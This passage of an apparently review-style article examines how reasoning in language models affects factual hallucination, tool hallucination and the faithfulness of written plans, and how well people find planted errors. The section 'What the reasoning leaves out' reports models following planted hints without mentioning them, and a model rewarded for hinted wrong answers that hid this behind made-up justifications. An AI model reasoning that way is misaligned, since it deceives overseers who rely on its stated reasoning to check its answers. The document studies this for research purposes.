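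A model can become more confident in a guess as it reasons, even without new evidence. Asked when a researcher received an award, gpt-oss-20b first suggested "maybe in 2005". It then wrote about checking a CV and a website, neither of which it could open, became "fairly sure" and gave the wrong year. Zhao and colleagues also found that the wrong answer first appeared 46% of the way through the reasoning at low effort and 17% of the way through at high effort. They describe this as appearing earlier, but the high-effort reasoning was eight times as long, so the wrong answer appeared after more text. The model may have spent more text going over a guess it had already made.

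Their explanation for the flat accuracy is that reasoning can't add information that the model lacks. Suppose a question has m equally likely answers, and let I be the amount of information that the trained model holds about the right one. However long the model reasons,

probability of not giving the right answer ≥ 1 − (I + log 2) / log m

If a birthday could fall on any of 365 days, a model that has learned nothing about it (I = 0) must fail at least 88% of the time, though it can avoid hallucinating by abstaining. This limit is weak when the model has learned the fact or can look it up. With a search tool, more reasoning raised GPT-5 mini's accuracy on hard research questions from 41.2% to 53.0% and cut wrong answers from 16.6% to 8.0%. Without the tool, nearly 20 times as much reasoning left accuracy unchanged and raised wrong answers by over 10 percentage points.

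### With and without reasoning

Turning reasoning on often helped more than lengthening it. The next table gives Zhao and colleagues' SimpleQA results as percentages. The last column is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model attempted.

| Model and setting | Right | Wrong | No answer | Wrong among attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 20.1 | 24.5 | 55.4 | 55 |
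| GPT-5, low effort | 41.4 | 14.9 | 43.7 | 26 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, no reasoning | 12.6 | 29.1 | 58.3 | 70 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning | 22.4 | 48.1 | 29.5 | 68 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, no reasoning | 23.0 | 37.5 | 39.5 | 62 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, reasoning | 25.9 | 46.3 | 27.8 | 64 |
| Qwen3-8B, no reasoning | 3.8 | 77.1 | 19.1 | 95 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning | 3.3 | 30.0 | 66.7 | 90 |

Only GPT-5 became much more accurate on the questions it answered. Gemini and Claude attempted more questions at about the same error rate, so they gave more wrong answers. Qwen3-8B had the largest fall in hallucination because it declined most questions, but it recalled no more facts. On FRAMES, whose questions often need several facts, GPT-5's accuracy rose from 14.6% to 64.9%. Its wrong answers also rose, from 10.4% to 15.4% of all questions, because it had previously declined three-quarters of them.

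All of these models date from 2025, so the figures may not hold for those of late 2026.

### Things that do not exist

A model can't recall a fact about something that doesn't exist, so it should always abstain or say it knows of no such thing. In *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) invented more than 60,000 names, such as "entermolecule chemistry" and the conference "Methods in Intelligent Human", by recombining parts of real ones. They kept only names that never appear in a collection of 2.3 trillion tokens. The table gives the percentage of answers about invented events, works and places in which the model failed to abstain.

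| Model | Does it exist? | What is it? | When? | Where? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.4 | 7.9 | 1.3 | 3.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4.1 | 8.3 | 9.7 | 12.3 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 47.5 | 86.0 | 77.3 | 85.2 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 15.2 | 66.8 | 48.5 | 64.0 |
| gpt-oss-20b, low effort | 4.7 | 61.5 | 56.2 | 80.4 |
| gpt-oss-20b, medium effort | 3.9 | 57.7 | 38.0 | 67.5 |

The two reasoning models, R1-Distill and gpt-oss, hallucinated more than most of the others, though Gemma 3 hallucinated even more without reasoning. Model size may partly explain this, since most of the ordinary models were smaller than the two reasoning models. When Jung and Gonen compared Qwen3 models of different sizes, the hallucination rate on "where" questions about these names rose from 16% with 14 billion parameters to 43% with 32 billion. The grouping is also loose, because Qwen3 and Gemini 2.5 models can reason before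 answering but appear in other categories.

A larger reasoning budget didn't raise the hallucination rate. With gpt-oss-20b, medium effort did better than low effort on every type of question. However, these figures cover only finished answers, and at medium and high effort the model often reached its length limit before finishing. If this happened more often with the names that confused it most, the figures overstate the improvement.

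At both settings, gpt-oss-20b almost always answered correctly that an invented name didn't exist when asked directly, but gave details about it when the question assumed it existed. PEARL's plan for the murder with no stated motive had the same weakness. A plan that began by checking whether the thing exists might prevent many of these errors, but Jung and Gonen didn't test one.

### Tools that do not exist

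In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) studied a related failure, in which a model invents a tool or misuses an irrelevant one. Their test has two parts, each with 296 requests that the model can't fulfil. In one part, the user names a tool but the model has no tools. In the other, the model has only an irrelevant tool, such as a calculator for a question about the weather.

Researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B to use tools by reinforcement learning, once with a reasoning step before each action and once without. They then tried two remedies on the reasoning version: an instruction not to use unlisted tools, and preference training that taught the model to prefer admitting a tool was missing over inventing its output. The table gives hallucination rates as percentages and the score on ordinary tool-use tasks.

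| Version | No tool available | Irrelevant tool | Tool-use score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.8 | 54.7 | 0.22 |
| Trained without reasoning | 41.4 | 63.6 | 0.28 |
| Trained with reasoning | 90.2 | 100.0 | 0.45 |
| With reasoning, plus instruction | 87.5 | 98.9 | 0.44 |
| With reasoning, plus preference training | 55.8 | 71.4 | 0.34 |

Yin and colleagues attribute most of the increase to the reasoning step, since the two training runs were otherwise the same. But the model trained with reasoning also learned far more about using tools, so some of the increase may come from learning to use them more readily. Reinforcement learning on GSM8K, whose maths problems involve no tools, also raised both hallucination rates, which is evidence against the tool-use explanation.

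Switching on reasoning in an existing model had a smaller effect on the hallucination rate than training with reasoning. In Qwen3-8B, switching it on raised the rate from 4.1% to 5.4% when no tool was available and from 36.2% to 56.8% when an irrelevant tool was available. In Qwen3-32B, both rates rose by about four percentage points.

Preference training removed much of the hallucination but also almost half of the gain in usefulness. The researchers conclude that reducing hallucination unavoidably makes a model less useful, but testing two remedies on one small model is not enough to support that conclusion. An invented tool is also easier to catch than an invented fact, because a program can check each request against a list of existing tools.

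### Facts that the model has stored but cannot recall

The best evidence in favour of reasoning comes from *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, by Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues at Google and the Technion (2026). They tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and separated facts a model had never stored from facts it had stored but couldn't recall. They counted a fact as stored if the model, without reasoning, could supply it after reading the passage that leads up to it. They counted it as known only if the model could answer four questions about it. Two of these reverse the original direction, for example by asking which band played its first show at a certain club instead of where Oasis first played.

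GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts. They failed to recall about a quarter to a third of all the facts without reasoning, but only 11% to 12% with it. In models designed to reason, reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but couldn't recall directly, compared with 5% to 20% of the facts they hadn't stored. Reasoning helped most where recall was weakest. It raised Gemini 3 Pro's recall by 20 points on facts from rarely visited pages and by 11 on facts from popular ones.

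The definitions make the gap between storage and recall look larger than it might otherwise, because a fact counts as stored if the model succeeds on one of two tasks, but as unknown if the model misses one of four questions. The facts also come from Wikipedia, which developers almost always use for training. Calderon and colleagues left abstentions out of their scores, so the results show better recall but not whether the models were better at declining questions they couldn't answer.

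In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) found two reasons why reasoning helps with questions that need only one fact, one of which is extra computation. When they replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, accuracy on a corrected version of SimpleQA rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2%. The benefit peaked at about 2,000 tokens and then declined. Writing dots had not helped the models that Wei and colleagues tested in 2022, so models trained to reason may have learned to use the extra text even when it means nothing.

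The other cause is that recalling related facts makes the right answer easier to find. Without reasoning, the model named the wrong man as the tenth king of Nepal, but when it reasoned, it listed the kings in order and correctly reached Birendra. The researchers then switched reasoning off and supplied the facts from that list, except the statement that gave the answer, and the model again answered correctly. Across the two datasets, such lists helped much more than meaningless text of similar length.

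These facts can be wrong. On the corrected SimpleQA, 41.4% of answers were right when every fact in the reasoning was correct, compared with 26.4% when at least one was false. On a set of simpler questions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%. Hard questions might cause both false facts and wrong answers, so Gekhman and colleagues also compared attempts at the same question and found a smaller gap. When they kept only the attempts with correct facts, accuracy on the corrected SimpleQA rose from 27.9% to 31.3%. But they checked the facts with web search, and a system that can search could look up the answer instead.

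Their results give little support to the idea that reasoning helps by breaking questions into steps. Questions that needed several steps benefited no more than simple ones, though there were fewer than 100 multi-step questions. GPT-5's large gain on FRAMES gives the idea some support. Models may also reason in a way that isn't best for recall. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that explicitly telling reasoning models to think step by step improves their recall, although they don't need the instruction for maths. It also reports that reinforcement learning can teach them to recall more.

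### How both findings can hold

Reasoning can improve a model's recall and accuracy and still make it hallucinate more. Suppose a model can directly recall the answers to 60 of 100 questions, has stored another 25 answers that it can't recall directly, and never learned the remaining 15. Without reasoning, it answers the 60 and declines the other 40. With reasoning, it recalls 12 of the 25, which leaves 28 questions it should still decline. If it attempts 20 of those and gets them all wrong, its right answers rise from 60 to 72 and its wrong answers from 0 to 20.

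The studies also made different comparisons. Calderon and colleagues compared reasoning with no reasoning, on facts that the strongest models had nearly always stored. Zhao and colleagues mostly compared short reasoning with long reasoning, on harder questions and often with weaker models. Some reasoning can help a model recall a stored fact, but further reasoning then adds little. Whether the rate of false answers falls depends on whether the model declines to answer when it has not found the fact.

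### Training against hallucination

Three methods from 2026 try to change what the model does during its reasoning. They address different problems, so their results aren't directly comparable.

FaithRL rewards reasoning that stays faithful to a supplied passage. In *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026) showed that rewarding only the answer doesn't ensure faithful reasoning. On questions about news articles, 67% of a 1.5-billion-parameter model's answers were faithful to the article, but only 6% of its chains of thought had every sentence supported. During ordinary GRPO training, the answers became more faithful while the reasoning became less so.

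In FaithRL, a small checking model tests each sentence of the reasoning against the passage. The program cuts the reasoning off at the first unsupported sentence and has the model continue from the supported part. If the original attempt scores −1 and the new one +1, the opening they share averages 0, while training discourages the bad continuation and encourages the good one. When the answer is right, each supported sentence also gets 1 and each unsupported one −1, but when the answer is wrong, every sentence gets −1. The system subtracts points for repetition because the model could otherwise raise its score by writing true but useless sentences.

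The table gives averages over five datasets. Faithfulness is the percentage of answers that another model judged to have support in the passage.

| Model | Measure | Before training | GRPO | FaithRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Faithfulness | 66.2 | 77.3 | 79.8 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | F1 | 44.9 | 38.7 | 62.3 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Faithfulness | 81.3 | 80.0 | 83.5 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | F1 | 60.2 | 63.7 | 65.1 |
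| Qwen3-1.7B | Faithfulness | 90.1 | 81.8 | 91.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | F1 | 69.3 | 69.9 | 73.7 |

FaithRL had the best average every time, but it raised the faithfulness of the two Qwen3 models by only one or two points. Its effect on the reasoning was larger. For the R1-Distill model, the share of unsupported sentences in the reasoning behind correct answers fell from 21% to 8%. Removing the restarts lowered that model's faithfulness from 79.8% to 67.2%, so the restarts matter more than the rewards for individual sentences. Nie and colleagues used only small models, and FaithRL needs a passage to check against.

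GRIL trains a model to stop and ask when a problem lacks necessary information. In *Pause or Fabricate?*, Qiu, Wu and colleagues (2026) removed a sentence containing a number from each maths problem in a set. Models often noticed the gap, then wrote something like "let us assume" and carried on. In GRIL, a model that asks for the missing information receives it and can finish the problem. Asking after one failed attempt earns half as much reward as asking immediately, and asking after two earns a quarter. The reward for asking counts for 30% of the total, and the reward for solving the problem counts for 70%. Half of the training problems are complete, and asking about those brings a penalty, so the model can't succeed by always asking.

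The table gives results, in per cent, on incomplete GSM8K problems. The middle two methods are a warning in the prompt and supervised fine-tuning on the same data.

| Model | Measure | Untrained | Warning | Fine-tuning | GRIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Gap noticed | 4.6 | 45.7 | 64.6 | 90.8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Problem solved | 1.8 | 21.0 | 31.6 | 61.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Gap noticed | 28.0 | 81.5 | 90.3 | 88.0 |
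| Qwen2.5-3B | Problem solved | 20.6 | 54.9 | 62.7 | 73.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Gap noticed | 52.6 | 88.9 | 92.8 | 96.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Problem solved | 41.3 | 66.7 | 63.6 | 72.8 |

A one-line warning produced much of the improvement in the two stronger models, so Qiu and colleagues partly taught them to do unprompted what they could already do when told. A model can also find the gap in a maths problem by reading the text, but nothing in a question about someone's birthday shows that the model never learned the date.

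Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied recall from memory in *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (MARGO). They compared Qwen3-8B's answers to the same TriviaQA questions with and without reasoning. Reasoning changed 11.7% of all answers from wrong to right and 7.5% from right to wrong, a net gain of about four percentage points. The share changed from right to wrong was between 5% and 8% at every model size from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. Always choosing the better mode for each question would therefore score several points higher than reasoning every time, although some of the right answers lost to reasoning may have been lucky guesses.

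MARGO puts reasoned and direct answers to the same question into one GRPO group, so each reasoned answer is scored relative to the direct ones as well. Suppose one of four reasoned answers and all four direct answers are correct, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. The correct reasoned answer would get an advantage of +1.73 in a group of only reasoned answers, but it gets +0.77 in the mixed group, where each wrong answer gets −1.29. Wang and colleagues report that MARGO gives more reliable answers than the baselines on six factual benchmarks with Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, without a loss of ability in maths.

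The reason the method works is less clear. The prompt determines whether the model reasons, so lowering the advantage of every reasoned attempt equally doesn't favour one line of reasoning over another. Some of the benefit may instead come from questions on which every reasoned attempt fails. The model learns nothing from those under ordinary GRPO, but a correct direct answer in the group gives the failed attempts a negative advantage. None of the three methods rewards the model for abstaining, and MARGO scores an abstention −1, the same as a false answer.

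## Whether the written plan steers the answer and helps people check it

A written plan may not explain the answer that follows it, because a model can write a sensible plan and reach the right answer some other way. To test whether the plan affects the answer, researchers alter it, let the model continue from the altered version and see whether the answer changes.

In the earlier question about whether research spending grew faster than revenue, the correct plan compares growth rates and leads to "yes". Suppose a researcher changed the third step to compare the amounts by which each grew. If the model then answered "no", the plan steered the answer. If it still answered "yes", it may not have used the plan, or it may have corrected the mistake. A changed answer would show that a bad plan can do harm, but not that the original plan helped, since the model might have answered "yes" without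 it.

### Models that recover from bad steps

Reasoning models usually get back on course, as von Recum, Girrbach and Akata found in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026). They used 1,157 problems in maths, science and logic that all the models in the test had already solved. They cut off each model's reasoning at five points, from 10% to 90% of the way through, and altered it in one of seven ways:

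- Harmless changes: add a correct step written by another model, or reword all the reasoning so far.
- Noise: insert random characters into the last step, or replace it with an unrelated paragraph from Wikipedia.
- Misleading changes: add a wrong step, add an invented mathematical fact, or replace the last step with the start of reasoning about another topic.

Each model then continued its own altered reasoning eight times, and the researchers counted a recovery if at least five of the eight answers were right. Across nine downloadable models, recovery was nearly complete in most cases. The smallest model did worst, and early changes did more harm than late ones. The two strongest models stayed above 99% accuracy even after five wrong steps, each followed by some of the model's own reasoning.

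Recovery often began with an expression of doubt such as "Wait". About 15% of sentences in ordinary reasoning expressed doubt, and the share rose after every change except rewording, which lowered it to about 8%. The reworded text kept the content but lost the hesitations, and the models continued in the same confident style. Rewording also lowered accuracy more consistently than any other change. Style may be the reason, but so may the amount of text changed, since rewording altered all the earlier reasoning and the other changes altered only the latest step.

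Recovery can take a lot of extra text. The table shows the average percentage change in reasoning length for three of the models, not counting the inserted text.

| Model | Wikipedia paragraph | Wrong step | Invented fact | Rewording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | +665 | +32 | +66 | −37 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | +54 | +10 | +15 | −62 |
| QwQ-32B | +167 | +16 | +18 | −44 |

Irrelevant text made the models write much more than a wrong step did. Averages over all nine models are less informative, because Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus wrote about five times as much even after a correct step.

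Recovery helps accuracy, since one bad step doesn't have to spoil the answer. But if the answer stays the same after almost any change to a step, that step didn't determine it. In a further test, models continued altered reasoning written by other models. QwQ-32B recovered 97% of the time from the 1.5-billion-parameter model's reasoning, while the small model recovered 67% of the time from QwQ's reasoning and 65% from its own. Recovery therefore depended much more on which model continued the reasoning than on which model had written it.

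Recovery was easier because the models had already solved all of these problems and still had the question and most of the earlier reasoning to work from.

### When a wrong step changes the answer

The text influences the answer more when the problem is hard for the model. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) altered one step in correct solutions, removed everything after it and had the model continue. The table gives the percentage of continuations that ended in a wrong answer.

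| Model | GSM8K | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 3.9 | 22.3 | 40.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.4 | 62.8 | 65.5 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 5.1 | 2.7 | 16.8 |

Gemma normally gets 87% of GSM8K questions right, 75% of MMLU and 58% of BIG-Bench Hard, so it followed wrong steps more often on the tests where it normally scores lower. The steps were altered in different ways on different tests, but that doesn't explain the whole pattern. When Jia and Mu changed only numbers, Gemma's answer was wrong in 3.9% of cases on GSM8K and 64.5% on a harder arithmetic task. Within MMLU, the error rate ranged from 7.5% for high-school psychology to 53.7% for global facts.

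The BIG-Bench Hard figures are probably too high, because the automatic scoring marked some correct answers as wrong. People who checked a random sample found that 24% of Gemma's continuations on that benchmark followed the error, compared with 44% by the automatic count. That is still more than the 15% on MMLU and 0% on GSM8K. The reasoning model, R1-Distill, followed wrong steps less often than the other two models, but Jia and Mu kept only its longer solutions, so the comparison is less exact.

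It is harder to tell whether a model that recovers from an error has ignored it or corrected it. Jia and Mu had another model classify the recoveries, and the share it classified as silently ignoring the error ranged from 4% to 89%, depending on its instructions.

When a model recovers from faulty reasoning without saying so, its written reasoning doesn't support its answer, so a reader needs to know whether this happened. Han, Lee and Do (2026), in *RFEval*, started the reasoning of 12 open models with a false argument and checked whether the models explained any later change of position. By their definition, 49.7% of outputs were unfaithful, mostly because the model changed position without explanation. Taken literally, though, the definition also counts an output as unfaithful when the model openly rejects the false argument and keeps its original answer.

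The written steps mattered most in a task that resembles multi-hop question answering. In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) gave models facts about invented names and asked questions that took two to six lookups. The models wrote down the name they found at each step. The researchers then replaced one of these names with another whose facts were also provided, so they could predict the new answer. Qwen3-4B gave the predicted answer in 88.2% of cases.

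But a model's reaction to edited text doesn't prove that it had relied on the original. In a stricter test, the researchers left the text alone and replaced the model's internal activity at that step with activity from a run with the other name. This produced the predicted answer in 76.9% of cases, compared with 11.3% for replacements at a random position. Changing the underlying fact in the prompt in the same way worked only 83% of the time, so the written steps carried most of the information that led to the answer.

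The smaller Qwen3-1.7B relied on its steps less, scoring 54.8% on the stricter test. Its score fell from 68% with two lookups to 30% with six. Neither model had to recall real facts, so the results may not apply to questions answered from memory.

### Altering the plan itself

Most of these experiments altered steps in the middle of a solution. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Knowing What to Solve Before How*, altered the text before the solution. They trained models to write a "preplan", then a plan, then a solution. The preplan identifies the type of problem, useful tools and likely pitfalls, and the training rewarded plans that agreed with it. At test time, the researchers replaced the preplan and let the model write the rest. The table gives percentage accuracy on MATH, using a majority vote over 16 answers.

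| Preplan | Qwen3-4B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own | 97.2 | 84.8 | 65.8 |
| Its own, with sentences reordered | 96.4 | 82.6 | 57.8 |
| Generic text | 94.2 | 80.2 | 59.4 |
| From a different problem | 46.8 | 27.8 | 37.0 |

A preplan for the wrong problem hurt the models badly, so they were using what they had written. Replacing the preplan with generic text lowered their scores by only 3 to 6 points, so a wrong preplan hurt far more than a suitable one helped. Wang and Zhang conclude that a preplan's content matters but its order doesn't. Llama's results don't fit this, because reordering the sentences hurt it slightly more than removing the content. The models had learned in training to follow their preplans, so a model without that training might be harder to mislead.

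Bad plans can also harm agents that write software. *From Plan to Action* (2026) reports that these agents did worse with an incomplete plan than with no plan. In the earlier experiment with Claude's plans, better plans improved the summaries, so following a plan can help or harm depending on its quality.

### What the reasoning leaves out

A plan can influence the answer but leave out something else that also influenced it. In 2025, Anthropic tested this by adding hints, some right and some wrong, to multiple-choice questions. One hint was a remark that a Stanford professor had chosen A. After confirming that the models used the hints, the researchers checked whether the reasoning mentioned them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time.

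Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions. In another experiment, Anthropic rewarded a model for choosing wrong answers that matched the hints. The model learned to do so over 99% of the time, but in most test settings its reasoning mentioned this in less than 2% of cases. Instead, the reasoning often contained a made-up justification for the wrong answer.

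In question answering, a plan may not reveal where the answer came from. A model might plan to identify a person, look up two dates and compare them, but take its answer from a guess in the user's question. Every step would look reasonable, so a reader would have no reason to suspect that the answer came from the guess.

The exact percentages are less certain. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) compared three ways of deciding whether reasoning acknowledges a hint and concluded that a single figure such as R1's 39% is not an objective property of the model. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) found in a similar test that R1 described the influence of a cue 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek's ordinary model. Reasoning models may therefore disclose more than ordinary ones while still leaving out a lot.

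When researchers repeated the experiment with ten Claude models and twenty others, every model still followed some wrong hints, although the newer Claude models did so less often than the older ones. All thirty were more likely to mention a hint they had followed if it was wrong. The researchers could see only a summary of the newest models' reasoning, so their rates aren't directly comparable with those from 2025. The researchers also failed to reproduce R1's original results, partly because a newer judging model counted far more of R1's reasoning as acknowledging the hint.

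When a chain of thought omits a hint, the rest of its reasoning may still have affected the answer. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that any account in words has to simplify what happens inside a model, so a missing hint may make the account incomplete without making it false. The 2026 version reports that, on multi-hop questions, many of the chains of thought that failed the hint test passed other tests. For some models, over half did.

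Planted hints are also artificial, and Anthropic acknowledges that its questions were easy enough for the models to answer without much reasoning. But the problem can arise in ordinary use. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes models that give the same answer to two contradictory yes-or-no questions and justify it with a different argument each time.

### Whether people can find the mistakes

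A plan might help a person find errors even if it doesn't fully describe how the model reached its answer. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, tested this with 50 people recruited in university classes. GPT-5 answered maths, logic and HotpotQA questions in six formats, including a plain chain of thought, Plan-and-Solve and least-to-most. The researchers kept only questions that GPT-5 had answered correctly in every format, then inserted one error in some of the explanations.

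Each person looked for errors in all six formats for one question and rated how much they would rely on each format for another question. The table shows the results for three of the formats. The third column covers only people who pointed to a particular step in a faulty explanation.

| Format | False alarms on correct reasoning | Chose the step with the error | Votes for most helpful | Reliance (1 to 5) |
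|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain chain of thought | 2 of 26 (7.7%) | 21 of 22 | 11 | 4.04 |
| Plan-and-Solve | 5 of 26 (19.2%) | 12 of 21 | 13 | 3.88 |
| Least-to-most | 5 of 24 (20.8%) | 19 of 21 | 11 | 3.52 |

Lim and colleagues conclude that people prefer formats with plans and subproblems but check plain chains of thought more accurately. The evidence for this preference is weak, since Plan-and-Solve beat the plain format by only two votes and people said they would rely on Plan-and-Solve slightly less. The clearest difference was in confidence, with 16 people saying Plan-and-Solve made them most confident in deciding whether to trust the reasoning and 4 choosing the plain chain of thought.

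The difference in false alarms is three people. If the two formats were equally easy to check, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 42% of the time. The count also includes anyone who answered "I cannot determine", so some false alarms may reflect uncertainty.

The result for locating errors is stronger. People noticed that something was wrong about equally often with Plan-and-Solve (23 of 24) and the plain format (22 of 24), but they were much worse at finding the faulty step with Plan-and-Solve. A gap this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. One possible reason is that Plan-and-Solve describes each step twice, first in the plan and then in the solution, so readers have to look in two places. Least-to-most puts each small question next to its answer, and people located its errors almost as well as those in the plain format. But the errors differed between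 formats, and some may have been easier to find.

The study provides little evidence about how well people find errors in planned answers to factual questions. For HotpotQA, the researchers planted errors only in least-to-most explanations and a template-based format, so the Plan-and-Solve and plain explanations contained only maths or logic errors. They also tested whether people could find a faulty step, which is different from deciding whether to accept an answer. A more direct test would give people source passages and right and wrong answers to factual questions, with or without a plan, and count how many wrong answers they accept and right ones they reject.
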